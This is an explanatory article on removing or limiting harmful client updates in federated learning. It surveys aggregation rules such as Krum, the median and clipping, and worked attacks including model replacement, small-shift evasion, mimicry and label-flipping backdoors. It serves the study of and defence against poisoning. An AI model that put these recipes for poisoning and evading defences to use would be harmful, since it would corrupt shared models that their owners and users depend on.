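# Removing harmful client gradients before aggregation in federated learning

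## Federated averaging and what makes a client update harmful

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. A central server sends the current model to the participants, called clients. Each client trains it further on its own data and returns only the resulting change, and the server averages the changes to update the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Clients may be phones, as in Google's Gboard keyboard, or organisations such as hospitals and banks that cannot pool their records.

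The server receives model updates from clients but never sees their training data. Each update is a vector with one number for every model parameter, and some updates make the model worse. A client that sends a harmful update may be malicious, may have errors in its data, or may hold data unlike that of other clients. One remedy is filtering, also called selection, in which the server drops whole updates before combining the rest. Which updates a filter should drop depends on how the server uses them and on what counts as harm.

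### One round of training

Let w be the vector of model parameters and F_i(w) the average loss, or prediction error, on client i's data. McMahan and colleagues set the goal of training as minimising a weighted sum over clients:

F(w) = Σ p_i F_i(w), with p_i = m_i / Σ m_j

where m_i is the number of training examples on client i. One cycle of sending, training and combining is a round. In the simplest algorithm, FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent), client i computes the gradient of its own loss at the current model w_t, which is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and the server steps the other way:

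g_i = ∇F_i(w_t)
w_{t+1} = w_t − η Σ p_i g_i

Here η is the learning rate. If every client takes part, Σ p_i g_i equals ∇F(w_t), so a round of FedSGD is one step of ordinary gradient descent on the pooled data. This makes poor use of a slow network, because each round of communication produces only one step.

In federated averaging, or FedAvg, each client takes many steps before sending an update. Client i starts from w_t, makes several passes over its data in small batches to reach its own model w_i, and sends the difference g_i = w_t − w_i. The server applies the same formula as before, and with η = 1 the new model is the weighted mean of the clients' models. (Many papers instead define the update as w_i − w_t and add it.) In experiments by McMahan and colleagues, FedSGD took 626 rounds to bring a small network to 99% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, while FedAvg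 with five local passes and batches of ten took 20 rounds.

The server relies on each client to report its own dataset size m_i, so an attacker can increase its weight p_i by overstating m_i. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, prevents this by giving each of the n updates in a round the same weight 1/n. It also reports that papers differ in which version of FedAvg they use as the baseline.

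*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two settings that differ in who takes part in each round. Cross-silo training involves roughly 2 to 100 organisations, which are almost always available and can join every round. Cross-device training draws on up to ten billion phones or sensors. The server samples perhaps 50 to 5,000 of them per round, and 5% or more of those drop out. A given device probably takes part only once. One malicious client may have an insignificant effect among millions of phones but a large one among ten hospitals.

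Sampling also makes the number of malicious clients in a round, f, random, so a rule that needs f as an input has to use a guess. Dao and colleagues simulate 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, and sample 10 per round for one of their image tasks. If those 10 are drawn at random, about a third of rounds would contain no malicious clients and about 6% would contain three or more.

### Harm as a change in the loss

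Let a be the aggregate, the single vector that the server forms from the updates. For a small step, the loss after the round is approximately

F(w − ηa) ≈ F(w) − η⟨∇F(w), a⟩

where the angle brackets denote the inner product, positive when two vectors point broadly the same way and negative when they oppose each other. The loss falls if the aggregate has a positive inner product with the true gradient. When a is a weighted mean, the inner product splits into one term per client, and update i changes the loss by about −η p_i ⟨∇F(w), g_i⟩. An update with a negative inner product therefore pushes the loss up, though the loss may still fall overall if the other updates outweigh it. The same arithmetic holds for FedAvg, whose updates are not strictly gradients, because the approximation concerns the vector that the server applies and not how a client arrived at it.

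*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) includes this condition in its definition of a safe aggregation rule, requiring the expected aggregate to have a positive inner product with the true gradient. ("Byzantine" is the distributed computing term for a participant that may behave in any way.) The definition also limits how large the aggregate can get. The limit matters because the approximation ignores a term that grows with the square of the step, so a long enough update can overshoot and raise the loss even when it points the right way.

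The server cannot compute this because it does not have ∇F(w), which depends on all the clients' data. The nearest thing to ∇F(w) is the honest mean, the average over clients that follow the protocol on their own data, but the server would need to know which clients are honest to calculate it. Every filtering method in effect guesses the sign or size of an inner product with a vector that the server does not have.

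Even with the true gradient, the test misses backdoors, which make the model err only on inputs the attacker chose, such as photographs with a small added mark. An untargeted attack lowers accuracy overall and so raises the loss, but a backdoor leaves the model's behavior on other inputs unchanged. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) trained a digit classifier on the handwriting of 3,383 people, with about 100 images from each. Their attacker wanted the model to read sevens by certain writers as ones. With 30 target writers, those sevens made up around 300 images, less than 0.1% of the data, so even an attack that succeeded on all of them would barely change the average loss or ∇F. A backdoored update may even score well on the test, because it can also improve the model on the main task. The attacker in Dao and colleagues' experiments, for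 example, poisons 20 of the 64 examples in each training batch and leaves the others clean.

The right measure of a backdoor's harm is the loss on the attacker's inputs with their correct labels, instead of F. In an experiment, a researcher can measure the damage directly with the attack success rate, the share of backdoored inputs that the model classifies as the attacker wants. A deployed server usually cannot, because, as Sun and colleagues point out, defenders don't know the attacker's goal in advance.

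### Where harmful updates come from

In *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026) group malicious actors and what they call structural conditions together as threats that impair performance. This grouping is reasonable from the server's side, since either can produce an update that points in the wrong direction. However, the two causes differ considerably in how much damage they can do and in what the server loses by dropping the update.

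Malicious clients are the most dangerous. Some can only corrupt their training data, for instance by changing labels, which is called data poisoning. Others control the client's software and can send any vector, which is called model poisoning. Data poisoning always results in a changed update, so it is a special case of model poisoning. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) treats data-poisoning attackers as much weaker than model-poisoning attackers.

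Faulty data does similar damage unintentionally. Avent and colleagues list a preprocessing bug that inverts pixels or runs words together, a low-resolution camera whose pictures the software scales up, and a user who accidentally marks a recommendation as irrelevant. In a data centre, an engineer would find the inverted pixels by looking at the images, but in federated learning the images stay on the client, where nobody else can see them.

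Honest clients can also have data that differ from the rest. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) across clients when each client's examples are like a random draw from the common pool, and non-IID otherwise. Avent and colleagues list several ways clients can differ: in the inputs they see, in how common each label is, in what a given label looks like, in which label they attach to the same input, and in how much data they hold. Most experiments vary only the mix of labels. McMahan and colleagues sorted MNIST by digit, cut it into 200 shards and gave each of 100 clients two, so that most clients had examples of just two digits. With the same settings, FedAvg needed 229 rounds on this split, compared with 20 on IID data.

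A more adjustable method, now common, draws each client's mix of labels from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random shares that add up to one. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019) uses Dir(αp), where p is the overall mix of labels. A large α makes all clients' mixes alike, and as α approaches zero each client ends up with a single class. The paper splits CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, among 100 clients. In the most skewed settings, plain FedAvg reached 30.1% accuracy with no attacker present. Adding momentum at the server (a running accumulation of past aggregates) raised accuracy to 76.9% without dropping any client's update.

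Papers define α differently, so its values can't always be compared directly. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) uses another common convention, Dir(α·1), in which α is the parameter for every class. With ten equally common classes, α = 0.5 in this convention corresponds to α = 5 in Hsu and colleagues' notation. Dao and colleagues found values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in different papers on backdoors, which is one reason results in the field are hard to compare.

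Honest clients' updates can conflict with one another. *Federated Learning with Fair Averaging* (2021) defines a conflict between two clients as a negative inner product between their gradients. *Tackling the Non-IID Issue in Heterogeneous Federated Learning by Gradient Harmonization* (2023) reports such conflicts in simulations on non-IID data. With five clients, the lowest cosine similarity (the inner product after scaling both vectors to length one) fell from −0.06 to −0.12 as the data became more unequal, and with ten clients it reached −0.22. These conflicts are mild, but a server that looks only for disagreement will find it among honest clients.

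Disagreement between client gradients need not be harmful, either. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data* (2022) constructs a problem in which clients have very different inputs but the same rule links input to label for all of them. Their gradients can differ by any amount without the differences in data harming the shared model. The main drawback of removing an honest client with unusual data is that it may well be supplying information the others lack.

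### How far one client can move the mean

The plain mean offers no protection against a client that may send anything. Suppose an attacker wants the aggregate to be some vector V. Blanchard and colleagues show that a single client can bring this about by sending

g_n = nV − (g_1 + … + g_{n−1})

A malicious client that knows the other clients' updates can make the average equal any vector V by submitting nV minus the sum of those updates, where n is the number of clients. The other updates cancel in the server's sum, leaving nV, and dividing by n gives V. A similar attack works on any linear combination with fixed non-zero weights, so weighting by dataset size does not prevent it.

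Suppose four honest clients send the updates (1, 3), (2, 4), (3, 1) and (4, 2), which sum to (10, 10) and have a mean of (2.5, 2.5). A fifth client wants the aggregate to be (−4, −6), so it sends 5 × (−4, −6) − (10, 10) = (−30, −40). The server's mean of the five updates is then (−4, −6).

The construction assumes that the attacker knows the other updates, but an approximate version works without that knowledge. Sun and colleagues describe model replacement, in which the attacker trains the model it wants to install and multiplies its update by a boost factor, which equals n when η = 1 and all weights are equal. Late in training the honest updates are small, so the averaged model is close to the attacker's.

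A client that follows the protocol but trains on mislabelled data has far less influence on the average than one that sends arbitrary vectors. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) study this case in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, using the example of email users who mark spam as legitimate while a shared filter is training. They assume that each poisoned gradient lies within some distance A of the honest mean. If f of n clients are poisoned and every client computes a full gradient, the plain mean is off by at most (f/n)·A. They prove that once the honest clients' data differ enough, the plain mean gives a smaller learning error than leading robust aggregators, which replace the mean with rules designed to limit the influence of bad updates. The mean's fragility therefore supports filtering only to the extent that clients can send arbitrary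 vectors.

### Four responses to a bad update

A server that suspects the fifth client can do several things about it. It can remove the update and average the other four.

The server can also trim client updates separately for each parameter, or coordinate. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) define the two standard versions in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value in each coordinate. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean discards the largest and smallest fraction β of values in each coordinate, with β below one half, and averages the rest.

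Norm clipping keeps every update but limits its length. The server divides each update g_i by max(1, ‖g_i‖/M), where ‖g_i‖ is the update's length and M is the limit. Updates no longer than M stay unchanged, and longer ones shrink to length M without changing direction. Re-weighting lowers an update's share of the average, and methods differ in how they set the weight.

The table shows the result of applying each response to the five updates above, with β = 0.2, M = 5, and a weight of 0.1 for the fifth client and 1 for each of the others. The last column uses the mean of the honest updates as the true gradient.

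| Response | Aggregate | Inner product with the honest mean |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | (−4, −6) | −25 |
| Remove the fifth update | (2.5, 2.5) | 12.5 |
| Median or trimmed mean | (2, 2) | 10 |
| Clip to length 5 | (1.4, 1.2) | 6.5 |
| Lower the weight to 0.1 | (1.71, 1.46) | 7.9 |

Removal does best here because the server happened to remove the malicious update. If it had removed the honest update (4, 2) instead, the aggregate would have been (−6, −8), which is worse than doing nothing. That mistake combines a false positive (removing an honest update) with a false negative (keeping a malicious one). The other responses give up some progress, but none of them depends on a single yes-or-no decision. No client sent the median (2, 2), which takes its first coordinate from the second client and its second from the fourth. If the attacker doubles the length of its update, the results for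 removal, trimming and clipping stay the same, but the re-weighted aggregate drops to about (0.98, 0.49), so re-weighting protects the model only if the weight shrinks as the update grows.

Removing long updates can have the same effect as clipping them if the attacker knows the limit. Sun and colleagues consider a server that ignores any update longer than M, and note that an attacker who knows M will stay within it. In the example, the attacker would send (−3, −4), of length exactly 5, and the aggregate would be (1.4, 1.2), the same as with clipping. In their digit experiment, with one attacker in every round, a limit of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no effect on the main task. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. Tighter limits have little effect on the main task only while honest updates stay short.

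Terminology varies across the literature. Khan and colleagues use "filtering" for trimming coordinates as well as for dropping whole updates, though only dropping a whole update requires judging a client's entire contribution. "Client selection" means choosing which clients to invite into a round, and *DIST-FL* (2026) lists it as a separate server task from aggregation. Selection is usually random, but *Noise-aware Client Selection for carbon-efficient Federated Learning via Gradient Norm Thresholding* (2026) proposes a probing round at the start of training, in which each client computes a score from the size of its dataset and the lengths of its per-example gradients. The server keeps the clients whose score is at least a set fraction of the highest. This rule favours large gradients, whereas a length filter on updates removes large ones. A client that passes the probe can still send a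 harmful update in any later round.

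## Why harmful updates pass into the aggregate

In the five-client example, the update (−30, −40) is easy to catch because it lies far from the other four. An attacker who expects a filter will send a less conspicuous update. Most filters and robust aggregators rely on an update's distance from the others, but the harm it does depends mainly on its direction. Harmful updates get through mainly because they can lie close to the honest ones and still point the wrong way.

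### Distance and direction

In an example model with 10,000 parameters, honest updates scatter around a mean of length 0.3 because each client trains on different data. The standard deviation is 0.01 in every coordinate. The squared deviations add up across coordinates, so an honest update lies about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1.0 from the honest mean. Two honest updates deviate in unrelated directions, so they lie about √(1.0² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.41 apart.

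A malicious client sends the honest mean with every sign reversed. This vector is 0.6 from the honest mean and about √(0.6² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.17 from a typical honest update.

| Update | Distance from the honest mean | Distance from a typical honest update | Inner product with the honest mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.0 | 1.41 | 0.09 |
| Reversed mean | 0.6 | 1.17 | −0.09 |

An honest update consists mostly of noise. The noise accounts for all of its distance from the mean but barely changes their inner product, because random deviations across 10,000 coordinates largely cancel in the sum. The inner product varies by only about 0.003 around 0.09, so it is positive for practically every honest update. The reversed mean contains no noise, so a distance test ranks it above any honest update. The attacker could lengthen the reversed vector to just under 0.7, and it would still be closer to a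 typical honest update than another honest update is.

Suppose three of ten clients send the mean update with its sign reversed. The plain mean then keeps, on average, 40% of the honest step. Because the three reversed updates are identical, their average distance to the other nine clients is only 0.91, against 1.33 for an honest update. Krum, a rule that outputs the single update closest to its nearest neighbours, picks a reversed update, and the model takes a full step backwards. A filter that drops the three updates with the largest average distance removes three honest ones. Four honest and three reversed updates remain, so the aggregate keeps only a seventh of the honest step, less than it would with no filter.

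Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, named this kind of attack inner product manipulation. They accept the earlier proofs about robust aggregators but argue that these guarantee too little, because they only limit the distance between the aggregate and the honest mean. The aggregate is certain to point in the right direction only if that limit is smaller than the length of the honest mean, which is 0.3 in the example. Otherwise it may point backwards. The problem gets worse during training, because the honest mean shrinks towards zero while the noise remains. Blanchard and colleagues did require a positive inner product in their definition of a safe rule, but their guarantee for Krum assumes, as Xie and colleagues note, that the expected gradient is longer than a constant multiple of the noise. The example breaks this assumption because the noise is more than three times as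 long as the mean.

A better aggregator can't fully solve this. Peng and colleagues call a rule ρ-robust if its output is never farther from the honest mean than ρ times the largest distance between an honest update and that mean. They prove that when a share δ of clients is malicious, ρ must be at least the smaller of δ/(1 − 2δ) and 1. With three malicious clients in ten, this minimum is 0.75, so in the example no rule can guarantee an aggregate closer than 0.75 to the honest mean, a distance two and a half times the mean's length. A guarantee of 0.3 would require a malicious share below about 19%. These are worst-case limits, and a rule may do better against a particular attack.

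The coordinate-wise median is vulnerable to a version of the attack that uses long malicious updates. Xie and colleagues give an example with a single coordinate. Three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two malicious clients send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, an honest value with the wrong sign. The same can happen in the 10,000-coordinate example. If the honest mean has the same size in every coordinate, that size is 0.003, less than a third of the standard deviation. Three malicious clients can send extreme values with the opposite sign to the mean. The median of the ten values then falls between the second and third of the seven honest values, counting from the malicious end. For normally distributed values, this median is on average about 0.0026 on the wrong side of zero, so the model moves backwards by about 85% of the honest step.

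Xie and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients. Of these, 11 were malicious in the Krum tests and 12 in the median tests, close to the most that each rule can tolerate in theory. The malicious clients sent the average of the honest updates, reversed and multiplied by a factor. Krum failed at small factors, and even at 1, but withstood large ones. The median failed at both positive factors they tried, 0.1 and 10, and stopped making progress when the malicious clients sent zeros. According to Xie and colleagues, Krum had passed its original tests because the attacker sent a very long reversed vector, which Krum handles well.

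Larger batches of training data help by reducing the noise from random sampling. If every honest client used about 11 times as much data per update, the scatter in the example would fall from 1.0 to 0.3. Any vector pointing backwards would then lie at least as far from the honest mean as a typical honest update does. But when clients hold different kinds of data, larger batches do not make their gradients any more alike, as Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*.

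### Small shifts within the honest scatter

Malicious clients can also coordinate to send the same slightly wrong vector. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that such small shifts can defeat the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and combinations of them. The attack works because some honest updates always fall far from the mean. If enough of them fall further out than the malicious updates, the malicious value is in the middle of the range and a rule that looks for outliers keeps it.

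If 12 of 50 clients are malicious, their value becomes the median of a coordinate only when 26 clients are at that value or beyond it, so 14 of the 38 honest clients, or 37%, must lie further out. In a normal distribution, 37% of values lie more than 0.34 standard deviations above the mean, and the same share lies that far below it. A shift of about 0.34 standard deviations per coordinate can therefore pass in either direction.

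The formula in the original paper divides by all 50 clients instead of the 38 honest ones, which gives a shift of 0.58. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, uses the version that counts only honest clients, which gives 0.34. The results also differ when 24 of the 50 clients are malicious. Baruch and colleagues get 1.75 standard deviations, the honest-only count gives 1.43, and *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) reports a limit of about 1.5. The lower figures are the sound ones, because only honest clients can lie beyond the malicious value by chance. All of these figures assume that honest updates follow a normal distribution.

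A shift of 0.34 standard deviations is small, but in the 10,000-coordinate example the honest mean in each coordinate is only 0.3 standard deviations. If the 12 clients shift every coordinate against the sign of the mean, the median ends up at about −0.04 standard deviations and training stalls. The plain mean loses much less because the shift has a weight of only 12/50. It moves by 0.08 standard deviations, which leaves 73% of the honest step. A distance test doesn't catch the shifted updates, because they lie about 1.06 from a typical honest update, while honest updates lie 1.41 from each other. Even a shift of one standard deviation would only raise the distance to 1.41.

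In their experiments Baruch and colleagues used larger shifts than the 0.34 limit. They had 51 clients with IID data. On CIFAR-10, with about 20% of clients malicious and a shift of one standard deviation, every rule lost accuracy compared with the 59.6% that the model reached without an attack:

| Rule | Relative loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain mean | 28% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% |
| Bulyan (selection by Krum, then trimming) | 52% |
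| Krum | 66% |

Krum lost 33% with only 5% of clients malicious. It outputs a single client's update, so when it picks a malicious one, no honest updates dilute the shift. Bulyan did worse than the trimmed mean alone because its selection step discards honest clients and can raise the malicious share from 24% to as much as 48% before trimming. The conference version of *A Little Is Enough* describes the same effect more generally, in defences that consistently selected malicious clients and discarded honest ones. The plain mean did best here, though a single client that sends an arbitrary vector can control it.

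Small shifts can also carry a backdoor. In another experiment, 12 of the 51 clients trained the model to misread images with a bright square in one corner, while keeping every coordinate of their updates within 0.2 standard deviations of the honest mean. On CIFAR-10 the attack success rate was 81% with the trimmed mean, 84% with Bulyan and 95% with Krum, but 7% with the plain mean. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 4 to 8 percentage points with the three defences. The plain mean did fail against a larger shift. When the attackers used a full standard deviation on MNIST, the backdoor worked on every marked image.

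The attacker needs to know the mean and spread of the honest updates, but it does not need to see those updates. With IID data, Baruch and colleagues estimate both from the updates that the malicious clients would have sent if they had been honest. This is harder when the data distribution differs between clients, because a few clients no longer represent the rest.

A small shift does most of its damage by accumulating over many rounds, because it always points the same way, while the noise in honest updates varies and averages out. Some defences therefore look at a client's past updates, for example through worker momentum, a running average that each client keeps of its own gradients. Newer evasion attacks, such as the one Zhao, Shi and colleagues describe in *Good Gradients Poison Your Model*, adapt malicious updates to the region that each type of defence accepts.

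### Copies of one honest client

Malicious clients can do harm by copying an honest one. In the mimic attack, introduced by Karimireddy and colleagues, they all send the same update as one chosen honest client in every round. Each copy is a real update computed on real data, so no test of a single update can tell it from the original. A server could look for exact duplicates, but a slightly altered copy would have much the same effect.

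The harm comes from giving one client's data too much influence. Suppose 20 honest clients each send a single number, half of them +1 and half −1, so the honest mean is 0. Five malicious clients copy one of those sending +1. The plain mean moves to 0.2, while the median moves to +1 in every round. A rule that outputs one typical update, or the middle of a range, depends on which group is larger, and the copies make the +1 group larger.

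Karimireddy and colleagues ran the attack with 25 clients, five of them malicious. The geometric median in the table is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

| Rule | Accuracy, IID data | Accuracy, non-IID data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% |

With IID data, copying one honest client's update does little harm, because all honest updates are about equally good. With non-IID data, the copied client's data covers only part of the task, and Krum in particular can end up training the model on that part alone. The plain mean still works well because copying raises the chosen client's share of the average only from 5% to 24%, leaving 76% for the other 19 clients. Centred clipping, which limits how far each update can move the aggregate from a starting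 guess, also did well, reaching 91.5% accuracy on non-IID data.

These rules can lose accuracy on non-IID data even with no attacker present. Karimireddy and colleagues tested 20 honest clients on a non-IID split of MNIST with very unequal digit frequencies. The coordinate-wise median reached 80.4% accuracy, compared with 98.8% for the plain mean. The mimic attack is designed to worsen this weakness.

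### Corrupted labels

Clients that train on wrong labels often send updates that look ordinary. In a classifier with a single linear layer followed by a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, the gradient from one example is the matrix (p − t)xᵀ, where x is the input, p is the vector of predicted probabilities, and t is a vector with a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. A wrong label changes only t. Early in training, when the model gives each of ten classes a probability of about 0.1, the vector p − t has length of about 0.95 whatever the label. The gradient then has about the same length as it would with the correct label, but a different direction.

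Gradients from correct and wrong labels become easier to tell apart later in training. Once the model is confident and right about an example, p − t (the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label) is close to zero with the correct label and has a length of almost √2 ≈ 1.41 with a wrong one. Some filters rely on this growing gap.

*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies how much damage an attacker can do by changing only labels. The attacker knows the current model and the honest gradient. In every round, it picks the label changes that turn the average gradient furthest from the honest one, up to a fixed budget. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, with inputs scaled to length one, the attacker's gradients were on average between 1.0004 and 1.03 times as long as the honest ones, so a filter based on length would have had no basis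 for removing them. However, the experiments used a low learning rate of 0.001, which keeps the model unsure for longer, so the gap in length may be larger in other settings.

The attack also worked against rules that El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi had not designed it for. With a small neural network and IID data, it lowered accuracy under the median and the trimmed mean almost as much as a small-shift attack by the same share of clients. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the trimmed mean, which removed only the highest and lowest 10% of values while the corrupted share went up to 45%, but accuracy also fell under the median, which has no such setting.

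Changing the same number of labels at random did consistently less harm. Xie and colleagues offer a likely explanation in their discussion of earlier tests of the median, in which attackers replaced each digit with nine minus that digit. Such changes probably produce gradients on both sides of the honest ones, so they partly cancel, whereas an effective attack has to push every coordinate to the same side. An attacker who chooses which labels to change has some control over the side. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also found that, for the same number of wrong labels, an attacker usually does more damage by controlling many examples and changing a small share of their labels than by controlling few and changing a large share, because it has more examples to choose from.

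When clients hold different data, label corruption gets past robust rules even without this kind of planning. Peng and colleagues tested ten clients, one of which had changed its labels. In their most unequal split, where each client held a single class, the corrupted gradient was about as far from the overall honest gradient as the farthest honest client's gradient was. In that case, a distance filter cannot distinguish the corrupted client from an honest one with an unusual class.

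The plain mean performed best in this split, although every rule was less accurate than training without an attack, and the trimmed mean failed altogether when the model was a neural network. Peng and colleagues' theory is consistent with this result. When corrupted gradients are no further out than honest ones, their bound on the learning error is larger for the trimmed mean than for the plain mean by a factor of order 1/(1 − 2δ)², where δ is the fraction of clients that are corrupted. This expression is about 1.6 when 10% of clients are corrupted and 25 when 40% are.

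The ranking of aggregation rules changes when clients have similar data. With IID data and a linear classifier on MNIST, the plain mean was clearly the least accurate rule, and with a moderately unequal split, two filtering methods did best. Corrupted labels are therefore a reason to distrust filters mainly when honest clients differ a lot.

### Malicious majorities by sampling

Every robust rule assumes a maximum number of malicious clients in a round. A random draw can exceed that limit even when the malicious share of the whole population is well below the share the limit allows. If 20% of a large population is malicious and the server draws ten clients per round, the number of malicious clients drawn follows a binomial distribution with a mean of two.

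| Malicious clients among the ten | Share of rounds | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 32% | More than a server would expect from the average |
| 4 or more | 12% | More than Krum can tolerate |
| 5 or more | 3.3% | No honest majority |
| 6 or more | 0.6% | Malicious majority |

Krum requires n − 2f to be greater than 2, so with ten clients it can tolerate at most three malicious ones. Bulyan tolerates at most (n − 3)/4 malicious clients, or one when there are ten clients, but 62% of rounds would have two or more. The median fails at five, because the median of ten values is the average of the two middle ones, and five attackers acting together control one of them. A filter that always removes two updates per round, the average number of attackers, leaves at least one malicious update in the aggregate in 32% of rounds, even if it never makes a mistake.

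If each round has a 3.3% chance of lacking an honest majority, the probability that this happens at least once in 100 rounds is about 96%. One such round may be enough to replace the model unless the server limits the length of updates.

Drawing more clients makes such rounds much rarer. With 50 clients per round and the same 20% malicious population, the share of rounds with at least 40% malicious clients falls from 12% to about 0.1%, and roughly two rounds in a million lack an honest majority. The share of malicious clients in the population matters even more. With 1% of the population malicious and ten clients per round, 90% of rounds contain no malicious client, and about one round in 40 million contains five or more.

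Sampling therefore helps the defence in most rounds and hurts it in a few. Zhao and colleagues observe that small-shift attacks have little effect in cross-device training and attribute this mainly to the lower chance that the server selects malicious clients. An attack that must shift the model in the same direction over many rounds is weaker when its clients are often absent, but an attacker that needs only one round can wait until the server happens to select enough malicious clients. In cross-silo training, the same clients take part in every round, so if the number of malicious clients is within the defence's limit once, it stays there unless another client turns malicious.

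## Selecting updates by distance from one another

A server with no data of its own can still compare the updates it receives. Distance-based filters measure the distances between updates and drop those that are far from the rest. They assume that honest updates cluster together and that there are too few malicious clients to form a tighter cluster. This assumption fails when malicious clients send copies of the reversed honest mean, as in the ten-client example. Distance-based filters still stop cruder attacks, and many later defences reuse parts of them.

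### Krum and Multi-Krum

Two malicious clients can together defeat a rule that picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, because that update is always the one closest to the plain mean. One client sends an extreme vector that shifts the mean, and the other sends a vector close to the shifted mean. Suppose five honest clients send the single numbers 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and two malicious clients send 0.5 and −5. The mean of all seven is about 0.07, so the rule picks the malicious 0.5, which is the closest update to it.

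Krum, which Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) published in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, avoids this by ignoring each update's largest distances. It works as follows:

1. The server computes the squared distance ‖g_i − g_j‖² between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other updates. The sum is that update's score.
3. It outputs the update with the lowest score, and breaks a tie in favour of the client with the smallest identifier.

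Multi-Krum computes the same scores as Krum but averages the m updates with the lowest scores. Setting m = 1 gives Krum, and setting m = n gives the plain mean. The usual choice is m = n − f.

The rule requires 2f + 2 < n. A malicious update has at most f − 1 malicious neighbours, so at least n − 2f − 1 of the neighbours in its score are honest, and the condition ensures that there are at least two of these. A malicious update can therefore get a low score only by being close to some honest ones.

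With seven clients and f = 2, each score covers the three nearest neighbours, and Multi-Krum keeps five updates. The table gives the scores for the numbers above, before and after the first malicious client's update changes from 0.5 to 0.75.

| Update | Sender | Score, malicious value 0.5 | Score, malicious value 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | malicious | 98.70 | 101.51 |
| 0.5 or 0.75 | malicious | 0.50 | 0.0875 |
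| 0.8 | honest | 0.14 | 0.0525 |
| 0.9 | honest | 0.06 | 0.0425 |
| 1.0 | honest | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 1.1 | honest | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 1.2 | honest | 0.14 | 0.14 |

In the first case, Multi-Krum drops both malicious values, so the aggregate is 1.0, the honest mean. In the second, it keeps the malicious 0.75 and drops the honest 1.2, so the aggregate falls to 0.91. This value also lowers the scores of 0.8 and 0.9, because it gives them a closer neighbour.

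The switch happens at 0.7 because the six values from 0.7 to 1.2 are then evenly spaced, which makes the malicious value exactly as much of an outlier as the honest 1.2. The attacker also wastes a client by sending −5. If both malicious clients send 0.75, Multi-Krum drops 1.2 and either 1.0 or 1.1, whose scores tie, and the aggregate falls to 0.84 or 0.86.

### What the proofs guarantee

The authors' patent application, *Byzantine Tolerant Gradient Descent For Distributed Machine Learning With Adversaries* (2020), sets out the original theorem in full. It assumes that honest updates are independent, come from the same distribution and equal the true gradient g on average. With d coordinates and a noise of standard deviation σ in each, the typical length of the noise is √d·σ. If η√d·σ < ‖g‖, the expected output of Krum has an inner product with g of at least (1 − sin α)‖g‖², where sin α =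 η√d·σ/‖g‖ and

η² = 2 [ n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2) ]

Under further assumptions about the loss and the learning rate, training almost surely reaches a region where the gradient's norm is at most η√d·σ. The theorem gives no guarantee inside that region.

With ten clients and f = 3, the constant η is about 9.1, so the gradient must be more than nine times as long as the noise. In the 10,000-coordinate example, the honest mean is 30 times too short to meet this condition. Meeting it with larger batches alone would take more than 900 times as much data per update. When the malicious share is fixed, η grows in proportion to n, so a larger federation needs less noisy updates.

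Later work replaced this condition with a single number for each rule. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define the robustness coefficient κ* as the largest possible value of

‖aggregate − honest mean‖² / (average squared distance of the honest updates from their mean)

over all possible updates. A lower coefficient is better, and no rule can get below f/(n − 2f). For Krum, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) had proved an upper limit of 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)), using a version of the rule that counts one more neighbour. Bareilles and colleagues lower the 6 to about 5.83 and add limits for Multi-Krum. For 100 clients, their formulas place the coefficients in these ranges:

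| Malicious clients | Krum | Multi-Krum, keeping n − f | Lowest possible for any rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.07 to 6.15 | 0.22 to 1.92 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 1.58 to 7.77 | 1.33 to 4.43 | 0.33 |

Krum's coefficient stays above roughly 1 even when almost every client is honest, because Krum selects a single update with all of its noise. Multi-Krum averages several updates, which removes most of that noise, so it does better when f is small. With 20 malicious clients, the two methods' ranges overlap, and their worst cases may be similar.

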